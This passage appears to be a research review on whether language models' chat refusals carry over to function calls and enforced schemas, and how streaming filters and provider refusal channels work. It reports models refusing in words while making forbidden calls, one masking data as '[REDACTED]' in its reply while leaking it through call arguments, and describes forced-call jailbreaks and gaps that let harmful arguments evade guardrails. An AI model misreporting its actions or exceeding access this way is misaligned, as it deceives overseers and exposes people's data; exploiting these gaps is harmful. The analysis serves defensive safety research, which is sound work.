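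*Any-Depth Alignment* avoids part of this problem by moving the decision whether to refuse outside the answer. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the service makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the marker that normally opens the model's turn. In one version, the model writes up to 20 tokens in this copy, and the service stops the real answer if they contain a refusal. In the other, a small classifier reads the model's internal state at the marker, and the model writes nothing extra.

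After harmful openings of 500 tokens, the classifier version stopped 99.7% to 100% of Gemma 2 9B's answers on four sets of harmful requests. With Qi and colleagues' deeper training instead, the same model refused 47.0% to 61.3%. On eight sets of harmless questions, the classifier stopped at most 1.8% of answers, and none on the coding exercises in HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, refused less than 25% of the time after an opening of 100 tokens. With the side branch added, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

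This method could work under a schema, because the service could leave the side branch unmasked and stop the real answer itself, without waiting for an end-of-text token. But the main experiments cover harmful openings, prompt attacks and retraining, not enforced grammars. The classifier's accuracy on JSON and code under a grammar is uncertain, because it was trained on ordinary conversations, and Pan and colleagues found that function schemas blur the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The method also works only if the operator keeps it switched on, and someone who runs an open model privately can remove it as easily as any other filter.

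## Does a refusal in chat carry over to a function call?

When a function call is optional, a model can still refuse in words, which it cannot do when a grammar restricts its output to code. Even so, models make many function calls that carry out requests they would refuse in chat.

### Harmful arguments and harmful actions

A function call can do harm through the text in its arguments or through the action it performs. Suppose an assistant has two functions, `save_note(text)` and `delete_folder(name)`. If someone gets the model to write dangerous instructions as the text of a note, that text is the same as in a harmful chat answer, and it is just as dangerous if the function never runs. The call `delete_folder("holiday photos")` contains no harmful words, but running it can do harm, depending on whose photos they are and whether the owner agreed.

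A filter for harmful language might catch the dangerous note, but the deletion contains no such language to detect. Researchers also have to score the two differently. A judge reads the text of harmful arguments, while a program usually checks for harmful actions using rules, written in advance, that define the forbidden calls.

### Harmful text in the arguments

In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether six models would write harmful text as a function argument. For each of 50 requests from AdvBench, they forced the model to call a function whose description asked for the harmful text as an argument, and GPT-4 judged the results. The attack's success rate averaged 85% across the six models with one attempt per request, and 97% with up to five.

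The researchers offered three explanations: models had less safety training for function arguments than for chat, the forced call kept them from declining, and filters did not cover function calls. To test the first two, they moved the same material into an ordinary chat message and, separately, made the call optional. The table gives attack success rates for the three models in the chat test, including rates with a safety note that the researchers tried as a defence.

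| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced call | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Optional call | 2% | 34% | 32% |
| Same material in chat | 12% | 0% | 4% |
| Forced call, safety note after the user's prompt | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced call, safety note in the function description | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues take the low success rates in chat as evidence of weaker safety training for function arguments. But moving the material to chat also removes the forced call, so an optional call is a better comparison. For GPT-4o, forcing the call explains nearly all of the effect, since only 1 of the 50 requests succeeded when the model was free to decline. For Claude and Gemini, about a third of the requests still succeeded with an optional call and almost none did in chat, as one would expect if their safety training covered arguments less well. Some of the failures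 with an optional call may not be refusals, though, since a model may also skip a call that seems unnecessary.

The filter on Google's Gemini service stopped 34% and 30% of the requests in two prompt-based jailbreaks, but none in the function attack. In a follow-up test with up to five attempts, GPT-4o repeated the harmful text from the function argument in its final reply to the user for 96% of the requests.

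The safety note instructed the model to check the function before calling it and, if the function was harmful, to return an apology as the argument. It worked on all three models when it was in the function description. The models could still refuse in a forced call because the argument was free text and could contain an apology, but they rarely wrote one until instructed to. An attacker who writes the function description would leave the note out, so the provider would have to add it. The researchers tested the note with only one function design.

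These figures are now history. The models date from 2024, and Anthropic's newest ones reject forced calls.

### Refusing in words after making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) studied harmful actions by giving six leading models mock tools filled with invented personal data. The tools covered six fields, including finance, education and law. Each field had seven scenarios that asked for something forbidden, such as confidential records, and two that asked for something permitted. They varied the system prompt, the wording of the request and the enforcement of rules, and repeated every combination three times, which gave 17,420 usable runs.

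A program checked every attempted call against the rules. A run was call-safe if the model attempted no forbidden call, and text-safe if the final reply contained a refusal and none of the invented personal data. The benchmark's two main measures combine these:

$$\text{GAP} = \text{text-safe} \wedge \neg\,\text{call-safe}$$

$$\text{LEAK} = \neg\,\text{call-safe} \wedge \text{personal data in the reply}$$

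A GAP case is a run in which the model refused in words but attempted the forbidden call. A model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero, so a low rate does not show that a model is safe.

All six models produced GAP cases. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, they produced 219, or about 5% of the runs on forbidden requests. In 167 of these, the model attempted exactly one forbidden call. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, it refused in words in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. The equivalent figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%.

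The paper describes the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but the scoring program reads only the final reply, after all the calls have ended. A model may look up the records and then, because of what they contain, decline to pass them on. In a real system the lookup could itself be a breach, but this is less alarming than a model that refuses and then makes the call anyway.

GAP cases are also a minority of the failures. With the neutral system prompt, they made up 2% to 8% of runs for every model except GPT-5.2, where they made up 21%. Personal data appeared in the reply after a forbidden call in 11% of Claude's runs and 42% to 57% of the other models' runs.

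In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply but put the real values in the arguments of its calls, so someone checking only the reply would have thought the data was safe. In one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved to respect the access controls. It then reasoned that the tools had their own controls, and requested four sets of credentials. The rules blocked those calls, but nothing would have blocked them in the runs without enforcement.

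### How much the system prompt matters

The safety version of the system prompt told models to verify that a call was authorised, and to explain themselves instead of calling a tool if a request seemed to break privacy rules. The tool-encouraging version told them to call tools proactively. The table gives the share of runs on forbidden requests in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
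|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and function calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly affects the words. If so, the processes are still far from fully separate, because a few sentences of written instruction more than doubled GPT-5.2's safe rate.

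The prompt that encouraged tool use unexpectedly made DeepSeek use tools less, and nobody has explained why. The share of its runs without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and a run without calls automatically counts as call-safe.

Claude's high scores are also hard to interpret, because it made no calls in 74% of its runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, the six models were call-safe only 11% to 24% of the time. The researchers conclude that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement. This may underrate Claude, because making no call is a good response to a forbidden request, and excluding those runs removes most of its successes. Measuring how often Claude calls tools for permitted requests would be a better test of the researchers' explanation.

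### What blocking the calls changed

Each run used one of three settings. In the first, no rules applied. In the second, software recorded forbidden calls but let them through. In the third, it blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output.

With the neutral prompt, blocking lowered the share of runs that leaked personal data by between 6 percentage points (Claude) and 31 (GLM). It did not detectably change how often models attempted forbidden calls. The largest difference in attempts was 4.5 points, and the samples were too small to reliably detect a change of less than about 10 points.

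Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that runtime rules catch bad calls without deterring models from attempting them, but their experiment could hardly have detected deterrence. The models learned about the rules only when a call was blocked, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. A fair test would tell the models the rules beforehand. The safety prompt did something similar by instructing models to check for authorisation, and it reduced attempts at bad calls for all six models.

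Blocking tool calls is useful to an operator even if it doesn't deter the model from attempting them, provided the check happens before the tool runs. The operator should still count blocked attempts, because they show what the model would do if a rule were missing.

### The same task with and without tools

Every run in the GAP benchmark gave the model tools, so the benchmark compares the model's text with its tool calls in the same conversation. It can't show whether the model would have refused the same request in a chat without tools.

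*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared models with and without tools, using identical prompts. Two open models handled bank transfers under a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get round it. Llama 3.1 70B never proposed breaking the rules without tools, but with them it attempted a forbidden transfer in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the type of request. Mistral 7B with tools attempted one in 0% to 76% of runs. Without tools, Mistral's text broke the rules in 18% of runs for two of the five types of request, although the abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models.

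The paper also reports that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the tasks that required arithmetic but completed them in only 41%, exactly half that rate. Each setting had 50 runs, but the paper gives a total of 100 for this comparison, so the lower figure may come from dividing by the runs in both settings.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, grouped in threes that shared the same intent. Each group had one prompt for chat without tools, one for a model with tools, and a version of the second with added pressure or jailbreak-style wording. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or skipping a required approval. Each of the five open-weight models received 384 groups with a harmful request.

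The main measure, conditioned divergence, is the percentage of requests refused in chat that led the same model to make an unsafe call when it had tools. It ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Added pressure raised it to 66% for Qwen but had little or no effect on most other models.

To judge whether a refusal in chat carries over, we also need to know how often the model made unsafe calls for requests it did *not* refuse in chat. The published figures are enough to work this out. If $R$ is the share refused in chat, $U$ the overall rate of unsafe calls and $D$ the rate among requests refused in chat, then the rate among the others is

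$$\frac{U - RD}{1 - R}$$

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models were less likely to make an unsafe call for requests they refused in chat. The rate was about half as high for Llama and Gemma, but only slightly lower for Qwen. Command R's low rates are weak evidence about its judgement, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and all those calls were unsafe.

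A refusal in chat may also mean only that the model lacks the tools to comply. One of the prompts asks the model to pull a student's full academic history and email it, bypassing the normal procedure. Llama's whole answer in chat is "I can't fulfill that request," which could mean that it won't do it or that it has no access to the records. If some of these refusals are about access, they would disappear once the model has the tools, and the measure would count that as a safety failure. The tests of harmful text avoid this problem because a model can write harmful text in chat as easily as in a function call's argument.

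### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Like Pan and colleagues, they used a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. They calculated it from the model's activations on the chat prompts, taken just before the model begins its answer. A request's score along this direction is its refusal signal.

When tools were available, the average signal fell in four of the five models, all but Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call fairly well. A randomly chosen unsafe run had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one 76% to 86% of the time.

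A prediction does not prove that the weak signal causes the call, so the researchers intervened. Let $h$ be the model's activations with tools, $\hat r$ the direction scaled to length 1, and $s$ the score along it. They changed the activations to

$$h' = h + (s_{\text{chat}} - s_{\text{tools}})\,\hat r$$

This gives the model the same refusal signal it had for the matching chat prompt and changes nothing else at that point. If the loss of that signal were the only cause of the unsafe calls, they should disappear.

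The change eliminated 13% of the unsafe calls for Llama, 20% for Mistral, 24% for Qwen, 34% for Command R and 90% for Gemma, though Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls in this test. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model had usually made no call at all rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

The repair may have been so limited for several reasons. Llama's signal had not fallen on average, so there was little to restore. The direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some models. When the researchers removed it in chat, refusals rose instead of falling, from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. The repair also changes only a single score at one layer, while refusal may depend on several directions and layers.

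Strengthening the signal further is not a practical fix. In Mistral, a strong push along the direction cut unsafe calls on harmful requests from 27% to 1%, but it also cut tool use on harmless requests from 51% to 5%. A gentler push lowered unsafe calls to 17% and left harmless tool use unchanged. The direction seems to affect whether a model acts much more than which action it chooses.

### Can refusal training in text change the calls?

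Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this directly in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven small open-weight models one tool, which fetches a web page, and 296 harmful requests, each with a relevant web address. The models could call the tool or answer without it.

The models called the page-fetching tool for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests. In 33.6% of those calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. This share was 0% for Mistral 7B and 47% for Mistral Nemo. Unlike the GAP benchmark, this study scored the text that accompanied the call, so the model could not have written the refusal in response to what the tool returned. But fetching a page changes nothing in the outside world, and a cautious assistant might reasonably read a page before deciding what to do with it.

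The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls. In three models, harmful calls fell and harmless tool use stayed at 95% or higher. The drop was 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 55 for Hermes 3 and 62 for Mistral Nemo.

The other four runs don't help answer the question. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, Qwen2.5-7B kept repeating the same tool-call tokens, and Llama 3.2 3B's harmless calls fell to 81%. The researchers trained each model only once, with one set of training settings, so it is unclear whether the models or the settings caused these failures. The three successful runs still show that training a model to refuse in words can reduce its harmful calls, so refusals in chat and in tool calls are not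 completely separate.

Whether a model makes the call also depends on what the user wants. Replacing the harmful part of a request with a neutral verb such as "describe" raised calls by 19 points on average, while neutralising the topic raised them by only 8. The harmful purpose evidently reduced calls, but not enough to stop most of the models from calling.

A model can give harmful answers without calling a tool. Mistral 7B made very few tool calls, but 64.5% of its answers without one were harmful because it used what it had learned in training. It would have ranked as the safest of the seven models if the test had counted only tool calls.

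### Testing the comparison between chat and tools

In these studies, the chat and tool prompts often differ in more than whether tools are available. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that only their tool prompts name specific tools. A request to "use the patient record tool" may produce more calls just because it mentions the tool.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, controlled for this by varying only the instructions around each request. The requests came from AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks for agents. The table gives refusal rates for four of the eight open-weight models.

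| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Tools visible, told to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Instructions to act as an agent had little effect on refusals. All eight models refused less often once the tools were visible, even with instructions to answer in ordinary English. An explicit instruction to call a tool lowered refusals further. Differences in the wording of the request can't explain these drops.

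The scoring method changes at the first big drop in the table, which might explain part of that drop. Without tools, a guard model judged whether the answer was a refusal. With tools, a program checked whether the model had called one of the functions needed for the task. The program would miss a harmful answer in prose, which makes models with tools look safer than they are, but it could also count a harmless first step as compliance. The scoring change doesn't affect the later drop, from 55% to 10% for Llama 3.1 8B, because the program scored both conditions.

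Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were present. But to trigger a refusal, a request had to register as considerably more harmful than it had to in chat.

Pan and colleagues propose SafeKeep, a repair that uses this remaining ability. Before the agent acts, the same model reads the request and plain-text descriptions of the tools, then answers whether carrying it out would be unsafe. The agent then works with the original schemas. Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm from 23.8% to 70.6%. A version that kept the schemas during the safety check reached 45.0%, so the separate check and the plain-text format each contributed about half of the gain. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception and refused more often with the schemas. Judging from the overall accuracy figures, the share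 of harmless requests handled correctly fell from about 98% to 89%.

None of these comparisons between chat and tools depends on an enforced grammar. Models made the harmful calls when they were free to write a refusal instead, and a third of the calls that Nawal and colleagues recorded came with a written refusal. The grammar's mask therefore can't be the cause. The more likely causes are training that taught refusal mainly in conversation and the tool descriptions in the model's input. Letting refusals through a provider's grammar would not remove this weakness.

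Forcing a model to call a function can still make it much less likely to refuse, as happened with GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues published that result in July 2024, before OpenAI began enforcing schemas, so even this effect came from the forced call and not from a grammar.

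## When must output be checked, and what can such a check catch?

In many of the runs where GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply, it had already attempted the forbidden call. Even a perfectly accurate filter would pass these runs if it read only final replies.

A service can check at four moments. Later checks have more to read but less left to prevent.

| When the check runs | What it can read | What it can no longer prevent |
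|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The request | Nothing has happened yet |
| During streaming | The request and the answer so far | Text already sent |
| After the full answer | The request and the whole answer | Anything the service did not hold back |
| Before a tool runs | The function's name and complete arguments | Earlier tool calls |

Streaming means sending an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, which is why chat replies seem to type themselves.

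### How much text gets out first

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second. A filter reads the answer in blocks of 200 tokens and needs 0.3 seconds for each. The first block is complete after 2.5 seconds. If the service sends every token at once, another 24 go out while the filter is reading, so 224 tokens (about 170 English words) have left before the filter can stop anything. With speed $r$, block size $B$ and checking time $\tau$, the number is

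$$N = B + r\tau = 200 + 80 \times 0.3 = 224$$

Some of these tokens may be harmless. If the harmful part starts at the last token of the block, only 25 harmful tokens get out. An answer shorter than 200 tokens is complete before the first check begins.

Halving the filter's checking time saves only 12 tokens, whereas cutting the blocks to 50 tokens saves 150. But the smaller blocks require four times as many checks, each on less text. Below 24 tokens per block, this filter could not keep up with the model unless it ran several checks at once.

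The alternative is to hold text back until the filter has read it. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, which takes 12.5 seconds to write, the choice looks like this (assuming that a check of the whole answer also takes 0.3 seconds):

| What the service does | First text appears after | Tokens sent before the first possible stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sends at once, checks alongside | about 0.01 s | 224 |
| Checks each block, then sends it | 2.8 s | 0 |
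| Checks the whole answer, then sends it | 12.8 s | 0 |

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* documents a software library that adds filters to language models. By default, the library uses the block size in this example, 200 tokens, and sends each block to the user before checking it. As NVIDIA describes it, the next block is held until that check finishes, so 200 tokens would reach the user, not 224. Developers can change one setting to check each block before sending it.

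NVIDIA's filter checks each 200-token block together with the last 50 tokens of the previous block, so that it can follow a sentence across the boundary. The second check therefore reads tokens 151 to 400. If a field name is at token 20 and its value ends at token 350, no single check reads both the name and the end of the value. Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids this problem by keeping the whole conversation as context.

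### Why half a JSON object is hard to judge

Take a fact-checking program whose output so far is

```json
{"claim": "The Moon is made of cheese", "verdict": "
```

When a schema always puts the verdict after the claim, a misinformation filter that stops the answer at the claim may block a correct fact check, because the next word may be `false`. A filter that waits for the verdict has already let the claim through. Prose has the same difficulty, but a writer can put the correction first, which this schema doesn't allow.

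The last argument in a function call can change what the whole call does. Suppose a function for deleting folders takes a folder name, followed by a setting called `preview_only`. Two calls can be identical up to the value of that setting, yet the call only lists the files if the value is `true` and deletes them if it is `false`.

Unfinished JSON isn't valid, so a standard parser rejects it. A filter that checks output before it is complete needs a more tolerant parser, or it has to read the raw text, including brackets and codes such as `\u00E9` for é.

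Research on streaming filters addresses the more general problem of judging unfinished answers. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that detectors built for complete answers tend to stop harmful ones late, because they are more accurate with more text. The paper's monitor reads each token as the model writes it. It was trained on 29,000 prompt-response pairs with labels on individual tokens, and the training also used knowledge of how each response ends.

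Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, drop the search for the exact point where an answer turns harmful. Their filter, StreamGuard, instead estimates

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \Pr(\text{the finished answer is harmful} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ is the answer so far. To get training targets, they sample possible continuations of a partial answer and see how they turn out. On streamed output, StreamGuard's F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as the maximum) was 81.9, against 80.4 for a Qwen guard of the same size. That is a small gain, though the method needs no labels on individual tokens.

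An unconstrained model that starts a harmful response may still refuse partway through, and a filter trained on such continuations will factor in that possibility when it predicts whether a partial response will become harmful. The filter would therefore underestimate the risk under a grammar that allows no refusal. The service could correct for this by sampling continuations under the same mask. It can also check any text fixed by the schema before the model generates anything, which it can't do with ordinary prose.

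### A function call can wait

People read chat as it arrives, so holding it back makes them wait. A program can't run a function until it has all the arguments, so waiting for them adds no extra delay.

At 80 tokens a second, a call of 60 tokens takes 0.75 seconds to write. The filter from the example adds 0.3 seconds, so the function starts at 1.05 seconds, after the filter has read the complete call, including `preview_only`. The same applies to a JSON record that goes straight into a database. It applies less well to products that show the arguments while the model writes them, such as an editor that displays a file line by line, because the user would notice the delay.

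Real filters may be quicker. Microsoft says its guardrails add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check an exchange. The case for waiting is stronger for actions than for text, because an application may be able to remove a harmful paragraph from the screen but can't always restore a deleted folder.

### What the large services do

Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's classifiers have been able to end an answer partway through. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the reply breaks off after "Hello.." and carries the stop reason "refusal". According to an earlier version of the page, Anthropic bills customers for the output up to that point. The stop arrives as a successful response, so a developer who checks only for errors will miss it. With structured output, the program may receive an incomplete JSON object.

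Microsoft's Azure service, which hosts OpenAI's models among others, by default holds text back, checks it and releases it in chunks. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which sends tokens immediately and checks them in the background. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is about 250 tokens by the usual rule of thumb of four characters per token in English, close to the 224 in the example. Microsoft recommends this mode only for applications that can remove text after displaying it.

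Amazon Bedrock offers the same choice. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, it also checks first by default, and its asynchronous mode can't mask personal data. For Bedrock's agents, the default interval between checks is 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026).

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has the opposite default for checks on the user's input. *Guardrails* explains that these checks start at the same time as the agent to save time, so the agent may already have run tools before a check flags the input. Developers can make the agent wait for the checks, which *Guardrails and human review* recommends when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. Output checks run only on the last agent's final answer.

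The services also differ in what their checks read:

| Service | Function arguments | Structured answers and schemas |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, streaming classifiers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, plain model calls | No tool-call check; not stated whether the output filter reads them | Not stated |
| Microsoft, agents (preview) | Yes, before the tool runs, for eight listed kinds of tool | Not stated |
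| AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* | No | Answer text yes; function schemas no; answer schemas not stated |
| OpenAI, Agents SDK | Yes, if the developer adds a check to the function | The output check receives the structured answer; schemas not stated |

Amazon has the clearest gap. In the attack by Wu and colleagues, the harmful text was in a function's argument, which a Bedrock guardrail attached in this way would not check. It also would not check the function's description, its input schema or the data the tool returns. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows developers how to add three checkpoints of their own around tools. These protect an honest developer from users and outside data, but a developer who wants the harmful text will leave them out.

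Microsoft's check on agents is better placed. If it finds a problem in a proposed tool call, the tool doesn't run and the agent stops until the user writes again. But the guardrail on an agent completely replaces the one on its model. In an example from Microsoft, the model's guardrail checks for violent content, but the agent's guardrail checks for it only in the user's messages and the final output, so violent content in the tool calls goes unchecked.

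With OpenAI's toolkit, coverage depends on the developer's code. The sample output check receives a structured answer but passes only its `response` field to the guard. That is enough in the sample because the answer has no other fields, but a developer who added a `notes` field would have to change the code to check that too. Tool checks don't apply to OpenAI's hosted tools or to the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. OpenAI also lists handoffs between agents as an exception.

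One report suggests that Azure's output filter does read structured answers. Adriaan (2024), in *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, reported that the filter kept stopping GPT-4o halfway through extracting data from documents. A brochure of travel rates was flagged for sexual content. Very similar answers passed when the same schema was in the prompt but no grammar enforced it. The filter seems to have misjudged the structured output, but this is a single customer's report without a published explanation.

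The services also handle a broken filter differently. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the response details include an error message. NVIDIA's library ends the stream instead. OpenAI recommends denying the action if a review of sensitive cybersecurity work times out. For function calls in general, denial seems the better default because the caller can try again.

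### Between the check and the action

A check made before a tool runs can still come too early if something changes between the check and the run. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose an agent opens `list.txt`, finds a shopping list and decides to email it. Before the email goes out, another program replaces the file's contents with salary data. The call `send_file("list.txt")` is the same one the agent checked, but it now sends the salary data.

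Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study this problem in language-model agents, in *Mind the Gap* (unrelated to the GAP benchmark). They wrote 66 realistic tasks and adapted three defences from computer security: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the outside data has changed, and fusing tools so that less can happen between them. Together, these defences lowered the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

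A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on the gap between checking an action and carrying it out. One of them showed that the gap is common in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

Human approval can make the gap much longer. In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can save a paused run and resume it whenever the decision arrives. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent asks for permission to cancel order 123. If the approval comes a day later, the order may have shipped. A careful developer would check the order's status again just before cancelling it, and ask for approval again if the status had changed.

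### Reading the finished answer

An output check can catch a request that was split between the prompt and the schema, because the model's answer usually combines the two parts.

The study by Zhang and colleagues contains some indirect evidence for this. As a guard, GPT-4o missed most of the divided AdvBench requests even when given both parts, but as the judge it found harmful content in nearly all of its own answers to them. This doesn't show how well an output filter would do, because a judge in such tests is normally told which harmful request it is grading, and a filter is not. The result also doesn't measure false alarms.

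An output filter can't judge some answers without context. For example, `{"answer": "yes"}` could answer a question about the weather or about something dangerous. When a schema allows only a closed list of answers, nearly all the meaning is in the question and the options, so the filter needs the prompt and the schema as well.

Zhang and colleagues are sceptical of output checks, citing delay, cost and false alarms. They add that major services, such as OpenAI's and Google's, often omit these checks. Their points about cost and adoption have weakened. Azure filters the output of OpenAI's models by default, Anthropic stops flagged answers midway, and the activation-based filters described earlier need little compute. The claim about OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own baseline, in which they attribute most of GPT-4o's refusals to an external filter that replaced the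 model's text.

### When a harmful answer looks like a safety record

Zhang and colleagues also object that a filter that reads only the output can't distinguish an attacker from a safety researcher. Researchers keep records that contain a harmful question, a model's answer and a grade, and an attacker can obtain a harmful answer in the same form. The filter must then either block the researchers or let the attacker through. They illustrate this with a diagram but don't measure how often real filters make either mistake.

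A filter that reads only the output must treat identical texts the same way, whether a researcher or an attacker asked for them. If the text contains working instructions for something very dangerous, a service may reasonably block it for both, since it is dangerous whoever asked for it. The limitation matters most for milder material, where wrongly blocking a researcher does about as much harm as missing an attacker.

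Most services also know more than the output. With invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 100 such records comes from an attacker. Suppose also that 80% of the legitimate records, but only 2% of the attackers', come from accounts that the provider has approved for safety testing. Among records from other accounts, the attackers' share is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.98}{0.01 \times 0.98 + 0.99 \times 0.20} \approx 4.7\%$$

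Among records from approved accounts it is about 0.03%. If the service blocks these records only for accounts without approval, it stops 98% of the attacks and a fifth of the legitimate work. That is still a serious obstacle for researchers without approval, and it could easily be missed in an overall false-alarm rate because safety testers make up so little of a service's traffic. Stolen accounts would weaken the method, as would a gateway that sends thousands of customers' requests under one account.

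Another useful clue is where the words came from. In an ordinary audit, the researcher sends the answer under test with the request, and the model adds only a grade and perhaps a comment. In an attack, the model writes the harmful answer itself. The finished records can look alike, but a service can tell them apart by comparing the output with the request. Zhang and colleagues propose tracking the origin of each token as part of a remedy. The decoder already has part of this information, because it processes which tokens the grammar allows at each step and whether the model has a choice. This would not help when researchers ask a model to write new harmful examples for testing, so the service would still have to rely on the account in those cases.

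For function calls, a service can often check facts rather than guess the user's intent. A command that probes a server for weaknesses is legitimate if the server's owner ordered the test, but it looks the same if nobody did. For authorised security work, OpenAI advises developers to compare the target, action, arguments, caller's identity and time with the agreed scope of the test before the command runs. The reviewer then needs only the proposed command and the agreed list of servers, and the wording of the request hardly matters.

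## Can the interface keep a refusal available?

A model can decline only by writing tokens, so the designer of a structured-output service has to decide where to allow a refusal. The schema can include it as a valid value, or the service can provide a separate channel that the schema doesn't govern. The service can also rely on another system to stop the response.

Developers can build a refusal into the schema themselves. For a weather record, the grammar could look like this:

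```
output   ::= '{"result":' (weather | declined) '}'
weather  ::= '{"city":' string ',"temperature":' number '}'
declined ::= '{"declined":' string '}'
```

The model can now return either a weather report or a sentence explaining why there isn't one, and the program gets valid JSON either way. (The outer `result` layer is needed because OpenAI doesn't accept a choice between alternatives at the top level of a schema.) This option matters more on OpenAI's service than on Anthropic's, because OpenAI requires a value for every field, whereas Anthropic accepts optional ones. OpenAI also warns that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence in that case.

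All this helps honest developers, but a caller who wants harmful output will write a schema without a refusal option. A provider that accepts schemas from strangers therefore needs a refusal that the schema can't remove.

### OpenAI's refusal field

OpenAI introduced a field named `refusal` together with schema enforcement in August 2024. In its sample response, the field contains an apology, no JSON is returned, and the finish reason is the ordinary `stop`. A program that checks only the finish reason will miss the refusal.

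According to OpenAI's current guide, a refusal doesn't have to follow the schema. The guide doesn't explain how the decoder makes this exception. If a content filter cuts the answer off, the finish reason is `content_filter` and the JSON may be incomplete.

The guide is unclear about what produces a refusal. Its text attributes the `refusal` field to the model, but a comment in the sample code attributes it to OpenAI's safety system. The best evidence on whether refusals remain available in function calls is the 2024 announcement, which introduced schema enforcement for function calls and direct answers together and listed refusals as a general exception to it. The current guide covers only direct answers and refers readers elsewhere for function calls.

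### Anthropic's refusal stop

Anthropic states that a refusal "takes precedence over schema constraints". The response has the stop reason `refusal`, and any text in it may not match the schema. In the example in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the content is empty and a separate entry gives the policy area as cybersecurity. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* attributes this stop reason to safety classifiers. An Anthropic billing guide adds that the model's own refusals are separate but have the same stop reason. Only the model's own refusals are subject to the mask, and Anthropic states the rule for that case but doesn't explain the mechanism.

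The documentation is less clear about function calls. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says that arguments go through the same grammar software as JSON answers, but it doesn't mention refusals. Classifiers can evidently stop a response that contains a call, because Anthropic tells developers to drop certain calls made before a classifier stopped one model and another took over. When a classifier stops a response, the stop reason is `refusal` instead of `tool_use`, the usual signal to run a function. A program that runs every call without checking the stop reason would defeat this protection.

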